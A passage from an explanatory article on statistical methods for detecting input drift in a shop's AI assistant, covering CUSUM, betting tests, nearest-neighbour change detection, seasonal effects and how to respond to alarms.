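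Their 5% false alarm rate is also for a whole stream, and the streams are short. If the drift-free streams had 400 inputs, like the ones with drift, our shop would process about 274 streams a year and have roughly 14 false alarms. It would need a much stricter threshold to have only one a year.

The streams must also resemble real traffic. Leong set a threshold using prompts from one source, then added harmless prompts from other sources, including general chat, code and creative writing. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The shop should therefore use complete past weeks of messages, including weekends and sales, instead of a selection of typical ones.

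### Separate scores for groups

Scoring private and trade customers separately helps when changes in the two groups would cancel out in a combined score, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is about 40%. Testing each group at 0.5% instead, which is called the Bonferroni correction, keeps that chance at or below 5% even if the groups are not independent.

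Each group also needs its own threshold. Chance alone produces a centroid distance about ten times as large in a group with 200 messages a week as in a shop with 2,000, so a threshold set for the whole shop would constantly raise alarms for small groups. The engineers should probably monitor only a few groups for which they would respond differently to an alarm.

### Adding up small excesses

A monitor that looks at each week alone ignores a score that is slightly high for two months. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up such excesses. Let *z*ₜ be the score in week *t*, measured in standard deviations above its drift-free average, and let ε be an allowance for ordinary variation. Then

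$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-\varepsilon\big)$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when *C*ₜ exceeds a threshold. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later change.

In the following run, the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and drift starts in week 5:

| Week | Score | Score minus allowance | Running sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
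| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes in week 8, although no single score reaches 2. If weekly scores are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 weeks and detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about eight weeks on average. A simple threshold with the same false alarm rate, set at 2.75 standard deviations, would take about 25 weeks to detect the same rise. The simple threshold is usually faster for a very large change, so it makes sense to use both.

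Leong compared CUSUM with the KS monitor in a simulation that mixed a constant share of new prompts into the traffic. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect at least 80% of the changes. CUSUM did so at 4%, after an average of 931 prompts, or about three days of our shop's traffic. At 12%, CUSUM needed 88 prompts to detect a change, while the KS monitor needed 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes. The simulation favours CUSUM somewhat, because the scores came from an artificial distribution and every detector started exactly when the change did.

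CUSUM also adds up errors in the baseline. If the engineers set the drift-free average half a standard deviation too low, the error uses up the whole allowance, and a false alarm comes about every 27 weeks instead of every 340. Something similar may have happened when Leong tested CUSUM on mixed harmless traffic. Its false alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how CUSUM performs on such traffic.

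### Betting against the absence of drift

Another kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that scores will be higher than their drift-free average μ₀. After each score *s*ₜ, the stake becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(s_t-\mu_0)\big)$$

where λₜ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it sees the score. Suppose μ₀ is 0.1 and λ is 1. A score of 0.6 multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.9. Without drift, gains and losses balance on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 5%. Eight scores of 0.6 in a row would be enough to get there.

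The guarantee requires the true average, μ₀. In Leong's simulations of 500-score streams, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an estimate from 500 scores. The betting test was also slower than the KS monitor on the test streams, with an average delay of 35.7 prompts compared with 27.5 when both used the same reference scores.

### Nearest neighbours in a stream

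A nearest-neighbour test compares an old sample with a new one, but in a stream nobody knows where one should end and the other begin. Chen's monitor tries many dividing points. It keeps the last *L* messages, links each one to its *k* nearest neighbours among them, and counts how many links cross from one side of a dividing point to the other. With *n*₁ messages before that point and *n*₂ after it, the expected number of crossing links without drift is

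$$E[R]=\frac{2k\,n_1n_2}{L-1}$$

Suppose the window holds *L* = 200 messages, each linked to its *k* = 5 nearest neighbors. If the monitor divides the window before the last 40 messages and nothing has changed, about 322 of the 1,000 links should cross the divide. If those 40 messages are all about a new topic, almost none will. The monitor calculates this shortfall in standard deviations for every dividing point and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold. The dividing point with the largest shortfall also estimates when the change began.

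In simulations with 1,000 entries per vector, a threshold of 3.75 standard deviations gave an average of 10,000 messages between false alarms, or about a month of our traffic. A formula that assumes a normal distribution gave a threshold of 4.32, which would have made the monitor miss more changes. Chen's corrected formula gave 3.72, which is close enough to replace the simulations.

Chen also tested a version that uses all the messages since monitoring began. This version took longer to detect changes that came later, while the delay for the version that uses the last 200 messages stayed about the same. Detection also improved with more neighbours (*k*). With 100 entries per vector and a shift of 1.8, the monitor detected the shift within 100 messages in 21% of trials with *k* = 1 and 81% with *k* = 5, compared with 63% for Hotelling's test. With only 10 entries and a shift of 0.7, Hotelling's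 test was far better, at 69% against 15% for the monitor.

These trials covered only shifts in the average. The number of crossing links is the total number of links minus Henze's count, so in high dimensions the monitor would probably miss an increase in spread, as Henze's count did. The monitor's reference also moves. When a shift took 20 messages to complete, Chen's monitor still detected it in 64% of trials, about four-fifths of the rate for a sudden shift. But 200 messages are less than a day of our shop's traffic, and the average vector from the earlier example turns by only a tenth of a degree in that time.

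### Related messages and seasons

Most of these calculations assume that messages are independent. If the shop's 2,000 weekly messages come from 400 conversations, each with five nearly identical messages, they carry about as much information as 400 independent messages. The centroid distance expected by chance is then about 0.0008 instead of 0.00017. As with the neighbour tests, the engineers should keep each conversation together when they shuffle, or shuffle whole days if events such as a website failure lead many customers to write about the same thing. Leong suggests taking fewer texts from each session, but warns that this alone doesn't make the remaining texts exchangeable with the reference.

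Seasonal change is harder to deal with because it is real. Chen applied the neighbour monitor to a year of phone calls among 106 people at a university, treating each day's network of calls as one observation. With one distance measure it found three changes, and with another it found six, mostly near dates such as the start and end of term. The monitor was right that the pattern of calls had changed, but anybody with a calendar could have predicted it. (Chen used the term dates from 2015–16, since those for 2004–05 were not available online.)

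Our shop can avoid some predictable alarms by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, or by using windows of whole weeks. For Christmas it can use last December as the reference, if it has kept the messages or their average vector. But one December doesn't show how much Decembers normally vary, so the threshold will be partly a guess. The comparison with March is still useful as a record of slow change, even if it no longer triggers an alarm.

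### Finding the messages responsible

When the average has moved, the engineers can calculate how much each message contributed. If **a** is the average unit vector for March and **b** the one for this week, then

$$\lVert\mathbf b-\mathbf a\rVert^2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{\mathbf c}_j-\mathbf a)\cdot(\mathbf b-\mathbf a)$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one current message. In the earlier example, the vectors for 40 of the 2,000 messages turned to a right angle. Those 40 messages each have a term of 0.04 and the rest have 0, so sorting by this term puts the 40 at the top.

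If a topic has disappeared, its messages are in the March sample. The engineers can compute the same term for the March messages, and the lowest values will belong to the missing topic. If the averages are equal, every term is zero, and the engineers need to look for each message's neighbours in the other sample instead. Current messages with none suggest a new topic, and March messages with none suggest a lost one.

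Any ranking puts some strange messages at the top, even in a week without drift. The engineers should therefore also read the top 50 from such a week to see whether this week's are different.

### Responding to an alarm

One lasting change can trigger an alarm at every check. In the phone study, Chen ignored an alarm if the score had already exceeded the threshold in the previous five days. The shop could similarly treat repeated alarms as one event until someone investigates it.

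The next step is to check whether the answers have become worse. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests correct labels for a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is at most 20%, the system keeps running and uses only actions that take few resources, such as adjusting the model's confidence or requesting more labels. Otherwise, it hands inputs to people and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version of the model. Waiting periods prevent it from doing either too often.

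Suppose the shop finds errors in 10% of the answers it checks. With 200 checked answers, a standard 95% upper limit on the error rate (Hoeffding's) is about 19%, just low enough to continue. With 50 answers, the limit is about 27%, which is too high. Both figures assume the shop calculates the limit only once, and a limit that has to hold at every step is higher.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on streams of images. The table shows the results for tissue images from different hospitals. The costs are in units they chose: 12 for retraining, 1.5 for returning to an earlier version and 0.05 for each label.

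| Response | Cost | Safety violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the error limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the error limit | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The "alarm only" system takes no action after an alarm, so its poor result is weak evidence of how a team that investigates alarms would do. The last two rows are more informative and suggest that checking a few labels is worth the extra effort, at least for these images.

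A company without quick labels can make the model more cautious after an alarm. Saeed and colleagues had their models answer only when the estimated risk of error was low, and tightened this rule once a detector fired. They measured the share of streams in which more than 10% of the answers after the change were wrong. On exam questions, this share fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. But on customer requests, half of which fitted none of the offered options, it rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, which also answered fewer requests. A stricter rule helps only if the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones after the change.

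The right response also depends on the cause. If the shop's encoder update has moved the representations of the fixed prompts, going back to the old version may solve the problem. If customers have started asking about garden furniture, going back won't help because the old version lacks the product information too. The shop needs to give the assistant that information.
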